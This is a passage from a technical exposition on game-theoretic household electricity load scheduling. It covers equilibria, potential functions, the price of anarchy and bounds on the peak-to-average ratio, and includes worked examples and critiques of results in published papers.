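Both kinds of symmetry multiply good and poor equilibria, though not always by the same factor. In the four-household game, renaming the slots turns one poor equilibrium into two. Exchanging C and D adds no more, because they share a slot. Renaming the slots also turns the flat schedule that pairs A with C into two, but here exchanging C and D adds two more, in which A is paired with D. The game therefore has four good equilibria and only two poor ones.

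The problem is equilibria that differ by more than a relabeling of households or slots, and these can arise without symmetry. The two-household game has both a good and a poor equilibrium, even though the fixed loads make the three slots different and the shiftable loads are unequal.

### Are most equilibria poor?

Poor equilibria often outnumber good ones, but not always. In the four-household game, four of the six equilibria are optimal. Every equilibrium is optimal in a game where each household has one identical 1 kWh load, all slots have the same cost and any load can run in any slot. A household in this game moves whenever another slot has at least 2 kWh less than its own, so at equilibrium no two slots differ by more than 1 kWh, which is as flat as whole loads allow.

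When loads are unequal, most equilibria can be suboptimal. Suppose five households have loads of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 kWh to divide between two slots. The only flat arrangement puts 7 and 8 together, with 15 kWh in each slot. Three other arrangements, with slot totals of 16 and 14 kWh or 17 and 13 kWh, are also equilibria. Each arrangement counts twice because the two groups can swap slots, so two of the eight equilibria are optimal. In a six-household game that Najy and colleagues searched exhaustively, four of the 50 equilibria had the lowest cost.

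Restricted windows can leave households in an inefficient equilibrium even when their loads are identical. Suppose A can run a 1 kWh load in slot 1 or 2, B can run one in slot 2 or 3, and there are fixed loads of 0.9 kWh in slot 1 and 0.1 kWh in slot 3. If A is in slot 1 and B in slot 2, the totals are 1.9, 1 and 0.1 kWh. Neither household gains by moving to the next slot, because that slot's total is only 0.9 kWh lower, which is less than the 1 kWh load being moved. If both moved, the totals would be 0.9, 1 and 1.1 kWh, and the PAR would fall from 1.9 to 1.1. A would have to take the slot B leaves, rather than swap with B, and B has no reason to move first.

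Indivisible games can also have a single equilibrium. Fabiani and Sagratella (2023), in *Best-response algorithms for a class of monotone Nash equilibrium problems*, give conditions for this in games where some decisions must be whole numbers, such as whether an appliance is on or off. They first treat the decisions as divisible and require best responses to be a contraction: when the other players' schedules change by some amount, a player's best response changes by at most a fraction α of it, with α below 1. They also assume a limit, set by a number β, on how far the whole-number best response can lie from the divisible one. If all players carry equal weight and none has more than i whole-number decisions, best-response dynamics end up within

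(2β ÷ (1 − α)) × √i

of every equilibrium that exists. Under a further condition there is exactly one equilibrium, and the dynamics can find it.

Plain daily-share billing does not meet the first requirement. A contraction would give the divisible version of the game only one equilibrium, but under this billing, two households with 2 kWh of divisible load each and two slots have infinitely many. If one household moves 1 kWh out of a slot, the other's best response is to move 1 kWh in, so α is 1 and the bound is infinite. Something else would have to tie each household to a particular schedule, such as a strong enough preference about timing.

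For large games with random loads, there is a precise count. Suppose N households each have one load to run in either of two slots, with C(L) = L². If S is the total load and D is the gap between the slots, the total cost is

L₁² + L₂² = (S² + D²) ÷ 2

Since S is fixed, minimising the cost means making the gap as small as possible. Mathematicians call this the number partitioning problem. It is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Ferreira and Fontanari, in *Probabilistic Analysis of the Number Partitioning Problem*, calculate how many divisions cannot be improved by moving a single number, when the numbers are drawn at random between 0 and 1. For large N the average is about

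2.764 × 2ᴺ ÷ N^1.5

These divisions are the equilibria of the scheduling game. With 100 households there are about 3.5 × 10²⁷ of them, or roughly one in every 360 possible schedules. Only two are optimal, the best division and the same division with the slots swapped, because two different divisions of random loads almost never have exactly the same gap. Ferreira and Fontanari sampled 100,000 random schedules for each of several values of N between 100 and 3,000, and the results closely matched the formula.

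Nearly all the equilibria in this game are therefore suboptimal, but only slightly. Ferreira and Fontanari estimate the typical gap at an equilibrium as about 2/N. With loads in kilowatt-hours, that is 0.02 kWh for 100 households that together use about 50 kWh, and the PAR is about 1.0004. A randomly chosen schedule would have a gap of about 4.6 kWh. When there are many small loads and no restrictions on timing, some load is nearly always small enough to move and narrow a sizeable gap, whereas in the four-household game the smallest load in the fuller slot was half of that slot's total.

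The best division, however, has a gap that shrinks roughly as fast as 2ᴺ grows, so it is far smaller than the adjustments possible by moving one load at a time. *Algorithmic Obstructions in the Random Number Partitioning Problem* (2021) proves that even among divisions with exponentially small gaps, the expected number of local optima grows exponentially with N. This suggests that a procedure that starts from an arbitrary division and makes only improving single moves will probably miss the best one.

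## Which equilibrium do households reach?

The equilibrium that households reach depends on the schedules they start from and the order in which they move. As Smets points out, the search for an equilibrium normally stops at the first one it finds. Households do not compare all the equilibria and choose the best one, because nobody can list them all in a game of realistic size. The search may also never stop, depending on the billing rule and whether households take turns.

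### Why households that take turns must stop

The usual way to prove that such a process stops is to find a potential function. The idea goes back to Rosenthal's 1973 study of congestion games, in which players share resources and the cost of each resource depends on how many players use it. Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2011), in *Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games*, credit Rosenthal with proving that these games always have an equilibrium.

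A load-scheduling game is a congestion game of this kind if every household has one 1 kWh load and pays a price p(L) that depends only on the number of loads in its slot. Rosenthal's potential adds up, for each slot, the prices the loads would have paid if they had arrived one after another:

Φ = Σₕ [p(1) + p(2) + … + p(Lₕ)]

When a household moves from a slot with Lᵢ loads to one with Lⱼ loads, Φ loses the term p(Lᵢ), the household's old bill, and gains the term p(Lⱼ + 1), its new bill. Φ therefore changes by exactly as much as the household's bill does.

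Suppose p(L) = L cents and nine households are spread over three slots as 6, 2 and 1. Rosenthal's potential is then Φ = 21 + 3 + 1 = 25. If one household moves from the first slot to the third, its bill falls from 6 to 2 cents and Φ also falls by 4, from 25 to 21. The total cost is a different function and falls by 8 cents, from 41 to 33.

In 1996 Monderer and Shapley extended the method to any game with a suitable function. They call the function an exact potential if, whenever one player changes strategy, it changes by the same amount as that player's cost. They call it a weighted potential if the two changes are in a fixed proportion for each player. Under daily-share billing, household n's bill changes by Eₙ ÷ E times the change in total cost, so total cost is a weighted potential for any cost function, convex or not.

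A finite game with a potential has what Monderer and Shapley call the finite improvement property: if players move one at a time and each move lowers the mover's own cost, the sequence of moves must end. Any switch to a cheaper schedule lowers the potential, even if it is not the household's best response, so no combination of schedules can recur. Under daily-share billing, households therefore stop at a local minimum of the total cost, which may not be the global minimum.

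The argument also gives no useful limit on the number of moves. *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2011) notes that in some congestion games, almost every starting point is exponentially many improving moves away from an equilibrium. Quadratic costs and daily-share billing allow a better limit. If every load is a whole multiple of 0.1 kWh and C(L) = L² cents, each improving move lowers the total cost by at least 0.02 cents. Households that use 50 kWh between them start with a total cost of at most 2,500 cents, so they can make at most 125,000 moves.

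Barbato and colleagues report that their procedure settles within a few rounds in simulations. With 50 homes, four shiftable appliances per home and wide time windows, it took 8 seconds on average when each appliance scheduled itself, and about 15 minutes when each home planned its appliances together. Joint planning takes longer because there are more options to check. If every appliance can start in any of 24 hours, scheduling them separately requires checking 50 × 4 × 24 = 4,800 start times in each round, while planning each home's appliances together requires checking 50 × 24⁴, or about 16.6 million, combinations.

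### How the start and the order decide the outcome

In the earlier four-household example, A and B have 5 kWh loads, C and D have 3 kWh loads, and there are two slots. The slot totals are 8 and 8 kWh at the good equilibria and 10 and 6 kWh at the poor ones. Suppose A uses one slot alone and the other three households share the second. The totals are then 5 and 11 kWh, and the total cost is 146 cents. Any one of B, C and D would pay less by moving to A's slot, but A would pay more by moving to theirs.

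| Next household to move | Loads in the two slots (kWh) | Total cost | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10, 6 | 136¢ | 1.25 |
| C | 8, 8 | 128¢ | 1.00 |
| D | 8, 8 | 128¢ | 1.00 |

Each of these moves leads straight to an equilibrium, where the process stops. B's move lowers every household's bill but prevents the better outcome, because no household will move after it.

If the starting schedule and the order of moves are random, one third of runs end at the poor equilibrium, whatever the sizes of the loads. Whenever three or four households share a slot, any of them gains by moving to the other slot, and once each slot has two, nobody moves. A is therefore equally likely to end up with B, C or D, and only the pairing with B is the poor equilibrium.

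A fixed order of moves can guarantee the poor equilibrium. Suppose all four households start in slot 1 and move in order of size, largest first. A and B move to slot 2, and C and D stay, which leaves 6 kWh in slot 1 and 10 kWh in slot 2. If the smallest moves first, C and D move and A and B stay, which is also the poor equilibrium. If a large and a small load move first, the households reach the flat schedule.

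In the two-household counterexample from Najy and colleagues, the equilibrium that households reach depends on the starting schedule and on who moves first. The cheapest schedule puts household 2's load of 2.5 kWh in the empty slot 3, and the worse equilibrium puts household 1's load of 2 kWh there instead. Six of the nine possible starting schedules lead to the worse equilibrium if household 1 moves first, but only three do if household 2 moves first. Whoever moves first usually takes the empty slot, and the total cost is lower when the larger load is there.

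### Does the total cost also fall under hourly pricing?

The theorem by Barbato and colleagues mentioned earlier applies to a tariff with hourly prices. Each appliance is a separate player and pays for its energy in each slot at a unit price p(L) that rises with the total load. This is hourly-share billing with C(L) = L × p(L).

The potential function is the total cost. The theorem requires small loads and a price function that meets a condition called regularity, which holds for prices such as aL or aL². If the theorem is right, appliances that improve their schedules in turn must stop at an equilibrium.

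Their corollary that the equilibrium minimises the total cost does not follow, as explained earlier, and the four-household example contradicts it under this tariff too. With a price of L cents per kilowatt-hour and slot totals of 10 and 6 kWh, A pays 5 × 10 = 50 cents and would pay 5 × 11 = 55 cents in the other slot. C pays 18 cents and would pay 39 if it moved. B faces the same costs as A, and D the same as C, so no household gains by moving, although the total cost is 8 cents above the minimum.

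The theorem requires each load to be small compared with the total, and the loads in this example are not. But the corollary does not hold for small loads either, because nearly all equilibria in the large random games described earlier are slightly above the minimum. The journal version by Barbato and colleagues repeats the theorem and the corollary.

The proof of the theorem also has two problems. Its formula for the change in an appliance's bill includes the cost of both the old and new slots before and after the move, although the appliance runs only in the old slots before the move and only in the new ones after it. The proof also uses approximations that drop small terms, which can determine whether a small move raises or lowers the total cost.

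The result still holds exactly for single appliances under the simplest tariff, where the price is aL. A schedule change that lowers an appliance's own bill by 1 cent lowers the total cost by exactly 2 cents, however large the appliance is.

The result can fail for the tariff used in the simulations, where the price rises linearly with demand up to a threshold and stays constant above it. This price function is not regular because its slope changes abruptly at the threshold. In four of the five settings, the threshold was between 25% and 40% of the highest demand the homes' supply limits allowed.

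Suppose the price in a slot with a load of L kWh is L cents per kilowatt-hour up to 10 kWh and 10 cents beyond that, and two slots have loads of 100 and 8 kWh. If a 1 kWh appliance moves from the fuller slot to the emptier one, its bill falls from 10 to 9 cents, but the total cost rises from 1,064 to 1,071 cents. The move raises the price for the 8 kWh already in the emptier slot, while the price in the fuller slot stays at 10 cents.

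### A household that gains while the total cost rises

Smets rejects the theorem for a different reason. In his counterexample, the price is 0.25 × L cents per kilowatt-hour. A household has a fixed load of 3 kWh in slot 1 and a shiftable load of 2 kWh, which it moves from slot 1 to slot 2.

| | Load in slots 1, 2 (kWh) | The household's bill | Everyone else's bills | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
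| Before | 101, 100 | 126.25¢ | 4,924.00¢ | 5,050.25¢ |
| After | 99, 102 | 125.25¢ | 4,926.00¢ | 5,051.25¢ |

The household gains 1 cent, the others together lose 2 cents, and the total cost rises by 1 cent. The peak rises too, from 101 to 102 kWh.

The move raises the cost of running the shiftable load from 50.50 to 51 cents. The household still gains because the move lowers the price in slot 1, where its fixed load is, which saves it 1.50 cents. Smets describes the general pattern as an incentive to move shiftable loads away from one's own fixed loads.

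The total cost can still rise when the loads are as small relative to the total load as the theorem requires. Smets repeats the calculation with a shiftable load of 2ε and a gap of ε between the two slots, where ε can be arbitrarily small. The household gains from the move as long as ε is smaller than its fixed load, and with a price of aL the move always raises the total cost by 4aε².

This refutes the theorem if the players are households with other loads running, as Smets reads the game, but not if they are single appliances. If the 2 kWh load were itself a player, it would stay in slot 1, because moving would raise its own bill by half a cent.

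The counterexample also does not show that households could go on changing their schedules forever. When the price is aL, the household game has an exact potential, but it is not the total cost:

Φ = (a ÷ 2) × [Σₕ Lₕ² + Σₙ Σₕ xₙₕ²]

The first sum is over the squared total loads, and the second is over the squared loads of each household in each slot. If all other households have a combined load of Y in a slot, a household that uses x there pays a × x × (x + Y) = a × (x² + xY). The formula works because the terms of Φ that contain x, (a ÷ 2) × [(x + Y)² + x²], equal this payment plus a × Y² ÷ 2, which the household cannot affect.

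In the example, the move raises the first sum by 4, from 20,201 to 20,205. It lowers the second sum by 12, because the household's own squared loads fall from 25 to 9 + 4 = 13. With a = 0.25, Φ changes by 0.125 × (4 − 12) = −1 cent, which equals the household's saving. Households that take turns must therefore stop moving load under this tariff, but they stop at a local minimum of Φ instead of one of the total cost. A household lowers the second sum by spreading its own load over several slots, so it may do this even if the combined load becomes less even.

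### Which prices guarantee an equilibrium?

The potential above assumes that the price is proportional to load. The game still has a potential if a constant is added to the price, even one that differs between slots, but it may not have one under other price functions.

Harks and colleagues study this question for weighted congestion games, in which players differ in size and each puts the same load on every resource it uses, as an appliance does when it runs at constant power for several slots. They prove that an exact potential is guaranteed only if the price function is affine (a straight line, such as aL + b). Under hourly-share billing, this corresponds to a cost function of the form aL² + bL.

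A game can have an equilibrium without an exact potential. In *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, Harks and Klimm (2012) identify which continuous price functions guarantee an equilibrium. With three or more players, an equilibrium is guaranteed if and only if the price functions are all affine or all exponential, of the form a × e^(φL) + b, where φ has the same value for every resource. With two players, it is enough that prices are monotonic and that the price functions of different resources are stretched or shifted copies of one another. These conditions also guarantee that every sequence of improving moves ends.

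For any other price function, including aL², at least one three-player game has no equilibrium, though other games with that price may have one. Harks and Klimm let players choose from any collection of sets of resources, whereas an appliance has to run in consecutive slots, so a price that fails in general could still guarantee an equilibrium for appliances. If every player uses only one slot, an equilibrium always exists when prices increase with load, according to a summary of earlier results in *A Unifying Approximate Potential for Weighted Congestion Games* (2020). The risk of having no equilibrium therefore comes from appliances that run for several slots and from households with several loads. Harks and Klimm cite an early result by Rosenthal that an equilibrium may not exist when players split their demand among resources in whole units, as a household with several 1 kWh loads does.

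There may be no quick way to find out which equilibrium households reach in a particular game. *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* reports that deciding whether a weighted congestion game has a pure Nash equilibrium is NP-hard in general.

Smets suggests that households could end up in an endless loop. His example uses a price of this uncertain kind, 0.2 × L² cents per kilowatt-hour. Each of three households has 6 kWh of fixed load and 6 kWh of shiftable load, and starts with all of it in its own slot. If household 1 moves 1 kWh to slot 2, its bill falls from 345.6 to 300 cents, but the three households' total cost rises by 14.4 cents. Smets argues that the other households would respond in the same way, but he works out only the first move.

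The loop does not occur if the households keep taking turns to play their best responses. The table shows one such run, with each household's shiftable load split into six separate 1 kWh loads.

| Household that moves | Its own load in slots 1, 2, 3 (kWh) | Total load in slots 1, 2, 3 (kWh) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 12, 12, 12 | 1,036.8¢ |
| 1 | 9, 2, 1 | 9, 14, 13 | 1,134.0¢ |
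| 2 | 3, 8, 1 | 12, 10, 14 | 1,094.4¢ |
| 3 | 2, 3, 7 | 14, 13, 9 | 1,134.0¢ |
| 1 | 6, 2, 4 | 11, 13, 12 | 1,051.2¢ |
| 2 | 4, 6, 2 | 12, 11, 13 | 1,051.2¢ |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 12, 12, 12 | 1,036.8¢ |

After six moves, no household can improve. The total load is flat again and each household pays 345.6 cents, as at the start, but each has moved its shiftable loads away from its own fixed load. A different order of moves or smaller steps might give a different result, so the run does not prove that this game never loops. Smets himself notes that the simulations by Barbato and colleagues all reached an equilibrium.

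Households may not reach an equilibrium even when one is guaranteed to exist. Feldman and Tamir (2012), in *Conflicting Congestion Effects in Resource Allocation Games*, analyse a game in which each job's cost is the load on its machine plus a share of the fixed cost of switching the machine on. If jobs split the fixed cost in proportion to their size, an equilibrium always exists, but best responses can cycle without ever reaching it. Sharing a machine reduces each job's share of the fixed cost but increases congestion, so sharing lowers a job's total cost only up to a point.

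Smets proposes to safeguard hourly pricing by rejecting any new schedule that raises the total cost. The total cost would then be a potential for the remaining moves, so the process would have to stop. But he points out that this gives households a reason to lie. A household that wanted to run a load in a forbidden slot could declare the load fixed.

### What happens when everyone moves at once

All these guarantees require households to take turns. If all four households in the example start in slot 1 and update at the same time, each sees 16 kWh in its own slot and nothing in the other. All four move to slot 2, find the same situation there, and move back. The PAR stays at 2 and the total cost at 256 cents forever, which is worse than at either kind of equilibrium.

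The earlier formula for a single move explains the failure. If households together move W kWh from a fuller slot to an emptier one, and the gap between the slots is G kWh, the total cost under C(L) = L² changes by

2W × (W − G)

When several households switch slots at once, the total cost falls only if their combined load W is smaller than the gap between the two slots' totals, but each household compares only its own load with the gap. With A alone in one slot, the totals are 5 and 11 kWh, so the gap is 6 kWh. B, C and D each have less than 6 kWh to move, so all three join A. Together they move 11 kWh, and the total cost rises from 146 to 256 cents. From then on, all four move back and forth together between the two slots.

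The same thing happens when C or D starts alone. Six of the 16 possible starting schedules are equilibria and the other ten lead to the endless cycle, so under simultaneous updating these households end up at an equilibrium only if they start at one.

In the journal version of their procedure, Barbato and colleagues have the appliances take turns by passing a message along a chain. Each appliance receives the total planned load for each slot from the previous appliance, subtracts its own planned load, finds its cheapest start time, adds its load back in at that time and sends the new total to the next appliance. This works because no appliance has to switch on until the plan is final.

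Devices that react to live prices have no such planning stage. Smets describes a hypothetical case in which the price drops, many smart meters start charging cars and running dishwashers at almost the same moment, the price rises, and the meters switch the appliances off again. He writes that shoppers take days to notice that strawberries are cheap, but meters can respond in a fraction of a second, and a sudden change in demand could destabilise the grid or even cause a blackout. The congested off-peak hours in the Texas simulation described earlier are a slower version of the same problem.

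Great Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 address such sudden jumps in demand by requiring new home and workplace chargers to wait a random time, by default up to 10 minutes, before they start charging or change their charging rate. The random delays turn the jump into a ramp, which is easier for the grid to handle.

A delay this short does little to lower the peak. The car in the 2010 simulations needs three hours at full power. If a thousand such cars respond to the same cheap hour, a random delay of up to 10 minutes staggers their starts, but after 10 minutes they are all charging and together draw 3.3 MW. To lower that peak, some cars would have to start hours later than others.

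## How much worse are the equilibria that are reached?

The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total cost. The price of stability is the total cost at the best equilibrium divided by the same minimum. Both ratios can use peak load instead of cost.

In the earlier example with loads of 5, 5, 3 and 3 kWh, the poor equilibria cost 136 cents and the good ones 128 cents, so the price of anarchy is 1.06 for cost, and for the peak it is 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25. The price of stability is 1 on both measures because the good equilibria are optimal. Under daily-share billing, the price of stability for cost is always 1 because the cheapest schedule is an equilibrium.

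The price of anarchy depends only on the worst equilibrium, even if households almost never reach it. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) therefore defines an average price of anarchy, which weights each equilibrium by the chance of reaching it from a random start. The paper studies players who gradually shift probability between strategies, but the definition works for any process that settles at an equilibrium. In the four-household example, a third of runs end at a poor equilibrium, so the average price of anarchy is 1.02 for cost and 1.08 for the peak.

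### Six households and 50 equilibria

Najy and colleagues measured how often households reach each equilibrium in a game with six households and six slots. Each household has one shiftable load, which can start in any slot and continues from the beginning of the day if it runs past the end. The loads use 1.5, 2, 0.67, 2, 5 and 0.33 kWh per slot and last 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 3 slots, respectively. A fixed load uses another 2 kWh in each of the last three slots.

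Six loads with six possible start times each give 6⁶ = 46,656 possible schedules. An exhaustive search found 50 equilibria. Najy and colleagues then ran best-response dynamics 100,000 times from random starting schedules, with households taking turns.

| Number of equilibria | Total cost | Cost above the cheapest | Share of runs | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 157.58¢ | – | 5.70% | 1.11 |
| 7 | 157.81¢ | 0.1% | 11.02% | 1.11 |
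| 8 | 158.25¢ | 0.4% | 14.05% | 1.18 |
| 2 | 158.69¢ | 0.7% | 11.08% | 1.18 |
| 16 | 158.92¢ | 0.9% | 41.68% | 1.18 |
| 12 | 162.47¢ | 3.1% | 16.47% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 163.58¢ | 3.8% | 0% | 1.38 |

Households reached one of the cheapest equilibria in only 5.7% of runs, and the lowest PAR in 16.7%. But most other outcomes were only slightly more expensive. The average cost across all runs was 159.19 cents, about 1% above the lowest. The average PAR was 1.18, about 6% above the lowest.

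Cost varies less than the peak because small deviations from a flat load have little effect on a quadratic cost. If half the slots are 10% above the average load and half are 10% below it, the peak is 10% higher than with a flat load, but the total cost is only 1% higher.

The worst equilibrium has a PAR 24% above the lowest, but it is reported as reached in 0% of runs. That figure may be rounded, because 100,000 random starts should hit any particular schedule about twice, and households that start at an equilibrium have no reason to leave it. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves a more extreme version of this pattern for congestion games, where the particular equilibria that establish the worst-case bounds are unstable when players learn gradually, so a random start has zero chance of reaching them.

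Poor equilibria are not always rare. In the six-household game, 16.5% of runs ended at equilibria that cost 3.1% more than the cheapest.

The published table cannot come from the loads printed in the paper. Those loads total 26.5 kWh, an average of 4.42 kWh per slot, and one of them uses 5 kWh in each slot where it runs. The PAR must therefore be at least 1.13, but the table has values of 1.11.

The costs do not match either. If the six loads start in slots 4, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 3, the slot totals are 5, 5, 3, 4.5, 5 and 4 kWh. With C(L) = L² cents, as in the paper's first example, this schedule costs 120.25 cents, far less than the supposed minimum of 157.58. A total load of about 30.5 kWh would fit both the costs and the PARs, so the simulation probably used different loads from those printed.

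### Does a good outcome become unlikely in a large game?

With M appliances and N time slots, there are Nᴹ possible schedules, only a handful of which are optimal equilibria. Najy and colleagues conclude that the probability of reaching one is of the order of N⁻ᴹ, which quickly approaches zero as the number of appliances grows.

Their own simulation contradicts this estimate. The four cheapest equilibria make up 0.009% of the 46,656 schedules, but households reached them in 5.7% of runs, more than 600 times as often. Under best-response dynamics, every run ends at one of the 50 equilibria rather than at a random schedule, and each equilibrium can be reached from many starting schedules. The four cheapest make up 8% of the equilibria, much closer to the observed frequency.

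Judging by the random two-slot games described earlier, the chance of reaching the exact optimum may still become tiny in a large game. But nearly all the other equilibria in those games are almost as good as the optimum.

Households also did well in a larger simulation by Najy and colleagues, reaching PARs that were almost always within 2% of the ideal. The simulation had 10 households with 20 shiftable loads each and a day of 24 one-hour slots, and they designed it so that several schedules had a PAR of exactly 1. Since each of the 200 loads has 24 start times, there are 24²⁰⁰ possible outcomes, or about 10²⁷⁶, not 200²⁴ as the paper states. That is too many to search for equilibria, so they recorded only the PARs that the households reached.

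They take this as a sign that near-optimal outcomes are more likely in larger systems. The test was favourable because a perfectly flat load was possible. In the 2010 simulation, by contrast, fixed loads and time windows kept the PAR at 1.8 even with divisible loads.

### Why many small loads keep the peak low

A simple bound shows why size helps. Suppose there are m slots with the same strictly convex cost function and no fixed loads. Every load runs for one slot and can use any of them. As shown earlier, a household under daily-share billing moves a load only if it is smaller than the difference in total load between the two slots.

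Let P be the peak at an equilibrium and w the smallest load in the peak slot. Since this load has no reason to move, every other slot must have a total of at least P − w. The total load S of the day is therefore at least P + (m − 1)(P − w), which rearranges to

P ≤ S ÷ m + w × (m − 1) ÷ m

The peak exceeds the average by less than the smallest load in the peak slot. Dividing by the average gives

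PAR ≤ 1 + (m − 1) × w ÷ S

For example, suppose the smallest load in the peak slot is a 1.5 kWh washing machine run and the day has 24 slots. If the average load is 10 kWh per slot, the PAR is at most 1.14. With ten times as much total load, it is at most 1.014. The limit depends on the size of a load relative to the total, so adding households with similar appliances lowers it.

In the simulation with 200 loads, the bound would be 1.115, or 11.5%, if all the loads were equal and ran for one slot, so the observed 2% is better than the bound. The bound would guarantee 2% only if the peak slot contained a load about one sixth of the average size.

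A second bound compares the equilibrium with the lowest achievable peak, P\*, and does not depend on the size of the loads. If the peak slot contains only one load, no schedule can have a lower peak, because that load has to run somewhere. If it contains two or more, the smallest is at most P ÷ 2. Substituting this for w gives

P ≤ (2m ÷ (m + 1)) × (S ÷ m) ≤ (2m ÷ (m + 1)) × P\*

The last step holds because no peak can be below the average. Rohwedder and colleagues cite the same guarantee for schedules that no single move can improve, and *Selfish Jobs with Favorite Machines* (Chen, Penna and Xu, 2017) gives it as the exact price of anarchy for identical machines. This ratio is 4/3 for two slots and 1.92 for 24.

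In the four-household example, the fuller slot at the poor equilibria has two 5 kWh loads, so the peak is 10 kWh. The average per slot is 8 kWh, which makes the first bound on the peak 8 + 5 ÷ 2 = 10.5 kWh and the second 4/3 × 8 = 10.67 kWh.

The worst case needs an unusual combination of loads. Suppose two 2.4 kWh loads share one slot of a 24-slot day, and each of the other 23 slots contains twenty-four 0.1 kWh loads. The peak is 4.8 kWh, and neither large load can do better by moving to a slot that already has 2.4 kWh. The best schedule has 2.5 kWh in every slot, so the ratio is 1.92. But a large load would do equally well in any other slot, so if one of those slots had slightly less load, a large load would move there.

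The price of stability for the peak is also 1 in this setting. Whenever a household moves, both slots end up with less load than the fuller one had before, so the peak never rises. Households that start from a schedule with the lowest possible peak therefore stop at an equilibrium with the same peak.

### When time windows restrict the choice

These bounds assume that every load can move to every slot. If time windows prevent this, the peak at an equilibrium can be much higher, even when all the loads are identical.

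Suppose 11 households each have a 1 kWh load to run in one of 11 slots. The windows allow the following two schedules:

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load at the poor equilibrium (kWh) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Load at the best schedule (kWh) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three loads in slot 6 can run only in slots 5 to 7. The loads in slot 5 can run in slots 3 to 5, and those in slots 3 and 4 can run in slots 1 to 4. The windows on the other side mirror these. Every slot a household can move to has at most 1 kWh less than its current slot, so no household can lower its bill alone. But if all households spread outwards together, the load would be flat.

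The equilibrium peak is three times the lowest possible, whereas the limit without windows would be 1.83. Some households are indifferent between staying and moving, but the high peak does not depend on this. Adding fixed loads of 0.01 kWh in slots 5 and 7, 0.02 in slots 3, 4, 8 and 9, and 0.03 in the outermost four would make every household strictly prefer to stay, and the peak would still be 2.9 times the lowest possible.

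The ratio can grow without limit as the number of slots increases, but only slowly. The same construction needs 49 slots to reach a ratio of four. For load balancing games in which each job can use only certain machines, Chen and colleagues report that the price of anarchy grows in proportion to log m ÷ log log m, where m is the number of machines. In those games, a job's permitted machines can be any set, whereas an appliance's permitted slots must be consecutive.

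The windows in the example look contrived, so small random differences between loads might remove the problem. Brunsch, Rutten and colleagues (2011), in *Smoothed Performance Guarantees for Local Search*, tested this mathematically by adding random noise to the job sizes and calculating the expected ratio at the worst equilibrium. When each job could use only certain machines, the noise did not change how fast the ratio grew. When jobs could use any machine but the machines had different speeds, the ratio with noise no longer depended on the number of machines.

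### Long runs and fixed loads

An appliance that runs for several slots can also leave gaps that no other appliance fits. Suppose three households each have a load that uses 1 kWh per slot for two slots in a row, and all loads must finish within six slots. If the loads start in slots 1, 3 and 5, the total is 1 kWh in every slot. If they start in slots 1, 2 and 4, the totals are 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 kWh.

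The uneven schedule is an equilibrium. Slot 6 is empty, but a household can use it only by also running in slot 5. The peak is twice the lowest possible, above the limit of 1.71 times for one-slot loads. When one-slot loads are identical and unrestricted, every equilibrium is optimal. Some households are again indifferent to moving, but adding fixed loads of 0.01 kWh in slot 4 and 0.02 kWh in slot 6 would make them strictly prefer to stay.

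A peak above the bound does not always mean that households have chosen badly. Beaude, Lasaulce and Hennebel (2015), in *Charging Games in Networks of Electrical Vehicles*, give an example with three cars that each need 1 kWh per slot for two consecutive slots. The fixed loads in the six slots are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 3 kWh. At one equilibrium the totals are 3, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 3 kWh, and at another they are 2, 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3. (The paper misprints the last total as 0 in both cases.)

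The peak is 4 kWh and the average is 3, so the excess is 1 kWh, more than the one-slot bound of 5/6 kWh. But no schedule has a lower peak. A flat load would need two cars charging in slot 1 and only one in slot 2, which is impossible if both cars that start in slot 1 charge for two slots.

Fixed loads have a smaller effect when shiftable loads run for one slot and can use any slot. If the peak slot contains only fixed loads, no schedule can lower the peak. If the peak slot contains a shiftable load w, the bound on the excess over the average still holds. But w can now be more than half the peak, so the limit on the ratio rises from 2m ÷ (m + 1) to 2 − 1/m. With two slots, it rises from 4/3 to 3/2.

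For example, suppose slot 1 has a fixed load of 1 kWh and a shiftable load of 2 kWh, while slot 2 has a shiftable load of 1 kWh. Moving only the 2 kWh load gains nothing, because slot 2 would then have the same 3 kWh total that slot 1 had. The best schedule swaps the two shiftable loads, which puts 2 kWh in each slot.

The same limit applies if households choose in turn but can't change their minds, because each choice becomes a fixed load for those who follow. Chen and Huang (2025) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Multi-Stage Machine Scheduling Games* that 2 − 1/m is the exact worst case when each job joins the least-loaded machine on arrival. With 24 slots, allowing households to revise their schedules lowers the worst case only from 1.96 to 1.92.

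### A limit on total cost

Although time windows allow the peak ratio to grow without limit, total cost has a firm ceiling when C(L) = L². If all loads are 1 kWh and run for one slot, the cost at an equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the minimum. Write xₕ for the load in slot h at the equilibrium and yₕ for the load at the cheapest schedule. At equilibrium, no load would find a lower total in the slot it uses at the cheapest schedule, even counting its own 1 kWh there. Adding this condition over all loads gives

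Σₕ xₕ² ≤ Σₕ yₕ × (xₕ + 1)

For whole numbers, y(x + 1) is never more than (5/3)y² + (1/3)x². Therefore

Σₕ xₕ² ≤ (5/3) × Σₕ yₕ² + (1/3) × Σₕ xₕ²

and so the equilibrium cost is at most 5/2 times the minimum. Piliouras and colleagues describe this as a standard result for congestion games. In the 11-slot example, the equilibrium costs 21 cents and the cheapest schedule 11 cents, a ratio of 1.91.

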